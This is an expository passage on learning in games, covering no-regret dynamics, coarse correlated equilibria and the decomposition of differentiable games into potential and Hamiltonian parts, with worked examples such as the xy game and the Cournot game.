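where aₜ and bₜ are the players' choices in round t. It measures how much more player 1 would have earned per round by always using the best single option, if player 2's choices had been the same. Some randomised learning rules bring average regret down to zero or below in the long run, whatever the other players do. Many do so by making an option more likely when the player regrets not having used it more.

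In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 each round, so its average regret is the share of rounds in which it cooperated. Players without regret therefore almost always defect. In matching pennies, players who cycle through the four profiles also have no regret, because each wins half the time and would have won just as often by always showing the same side. Yet in every round, the loser would have gained by switching.

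If every player's average regret tends to zero, the frequencies with which profiles are played approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues call this a folk result. A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker than a correlated equilibrium, since it requires only that no player would rather commit to one fixed option before hearing its private instruction. The result follows from the definition of regret, because the history of play can serve as the list of instructions. If a stricter measure of regret, which compares each option with every possible replacement for it, also tends to zero, the frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria.

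The set of coarse correlated equilibria is larger in some games than in others. In matching pennies, the only one gives each profile a frequency of one quarter, which matches the mixed Nash equilibrium. In Hi-Lo, any mixture of (A, A) and (B, B) qualifies, so players without regret could have an average payoff anywhere from 1 to 2. According to Quanta Magazine, the history of play can also drift, resembling one equilibrium after 100 rounds and a different one after 1,000.

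Whether this makes the pair an optimising system depends on what counts as its state. If the state is the players' current strategies, it is not enough for the averages to converge. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* cites work in which averages converge while the strategies cycle, diverge or behave chaotically. In the xy game, for example, players who take infinitely small steps circle the equilibrium forever, but their average position converges to it.

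The state could instead include the record of past play. The frequencies in that record approach the target, and if someone falsified part of it, accurate records of later rounds would eventually outweigh the error. But this standard is weak enough that a clock meets it. The average position of the tip of the minute hand is the centre of the dial, and the average returns there after someone moves the hand, although the tip never reaches the centre. Regret minimisers differ from the clock because their future play would change if the payoffs changed. They can therefore be said to optimise their history together, but their next joint choice need not be an equilibrium.

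In some games the players' choices settle as well. *Regret Matching with Finite Memory* (2012) studies players who calculate regret from a limited number of past rounds. These players settle on a pure equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game. In such a game, some series of improving switches leads to a pure equilibrium from any combination of choices. Every finite potential game is weakly acyclic. But according to *No-regret Learning In Games Is Turing Complete*, no algorithm can determine in general whether learners will converge to an equilibrium.

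### Separating descent from rotation

The Cournot firms and the players in the xy game use the same kind of gradient steps, but the firms approach their equilibrium while the players circle theirs. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) attributes the difference to how the players affect each other's incentives. The work came from machine learning, where engineers sometimes train neural networks against each other.

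Suppose each player wants to minimise a smooth loss, which is its payoff with the sign reversed. If there are two players and each chooses one number, a small increase in one player's number can change the slope of the other's loss.

| Game | Effect of player 2 on player 1's slope | Effect of player 1 on player 2's slope |
|---|---|---|
| Cournot | 1 | 1 |
| xy | 1 | −1 |

In the Cournot game the effects are equal, because each firm has less reason to produce more when the other's output rises. In the xy game they are opposite, because a higher x encourages player 2 to raise y, but a higher y encourages player 1 to lower x.

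In general, these effects form a matrix H, whose diagonal entries describe how each player's number affects the slope of its own loss. Any such matrix splits in exactly one way into

H = S + A, where S = ½(H + Hᵀ) and A = ½(H − Hᵀ).

Here Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped. Entries mirrored across the diagonal are equal in S, which is symmetric, and have opposite signs in A.

If A is zero everywhere, the game has an exact potential, and the players' separate steps add up to gradient descent on one function. This is the clearest case of two learners acting as one optimiser. If S is zero everywhere, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian. Half the sum of the squared slopes then stays constant when the players move in infinitely small steps. In the xy game this quantity is ½(x² + y²), so the players move in a circle.

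Most games have both parts, and the pair can then reach an equilibrium without descending a potential. Suppose each player in the xy game also has a small penalty for large numbers, 0.05x² for player 1 and 0.05y² for player 2. This adds to S and leaves A unchanged. With steps of size 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium is now multiplied by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901 at each step. After 100 steps, the distance is 0.61 times what it was, compared with 1.64 times without the penalties. The players spiral inwards and return after a disturbance, so the pair is an optimising system. With steps of size 0.3, however, the same players would spiral outwards.

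Balduzzi and colleagues use the split to design a better learning rule. Their symplectic gradient adjustment adds a correction, calculated from A, that pushes the players towards the centre of the circle. In the original xy game, with a correction of the same size as the ordinary step, their distance from the centre falls by about 9% at each step. But to calculate its correction, a player needs to know how its choice affects the slope of the other player's loss. The rule is therefore not uncoupled, and the players are following a joint procedure instead of each improving its own result. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) presents the same approach.

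The split describes how the players' incentives interact near a particular profile, and the balance between descent and rotation can be different elsewhere in the same game. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) notes that the players' slopes generally can't be written as the sum of those from a potential game, which the pair optimises, and a Hamiltonian game, in which the pair goes round in circles. In a Hamiltonian game S is zero everywhere, which makes A the same everywhere, so adding a potential game to it can never produce a game in which A varies from place to place.
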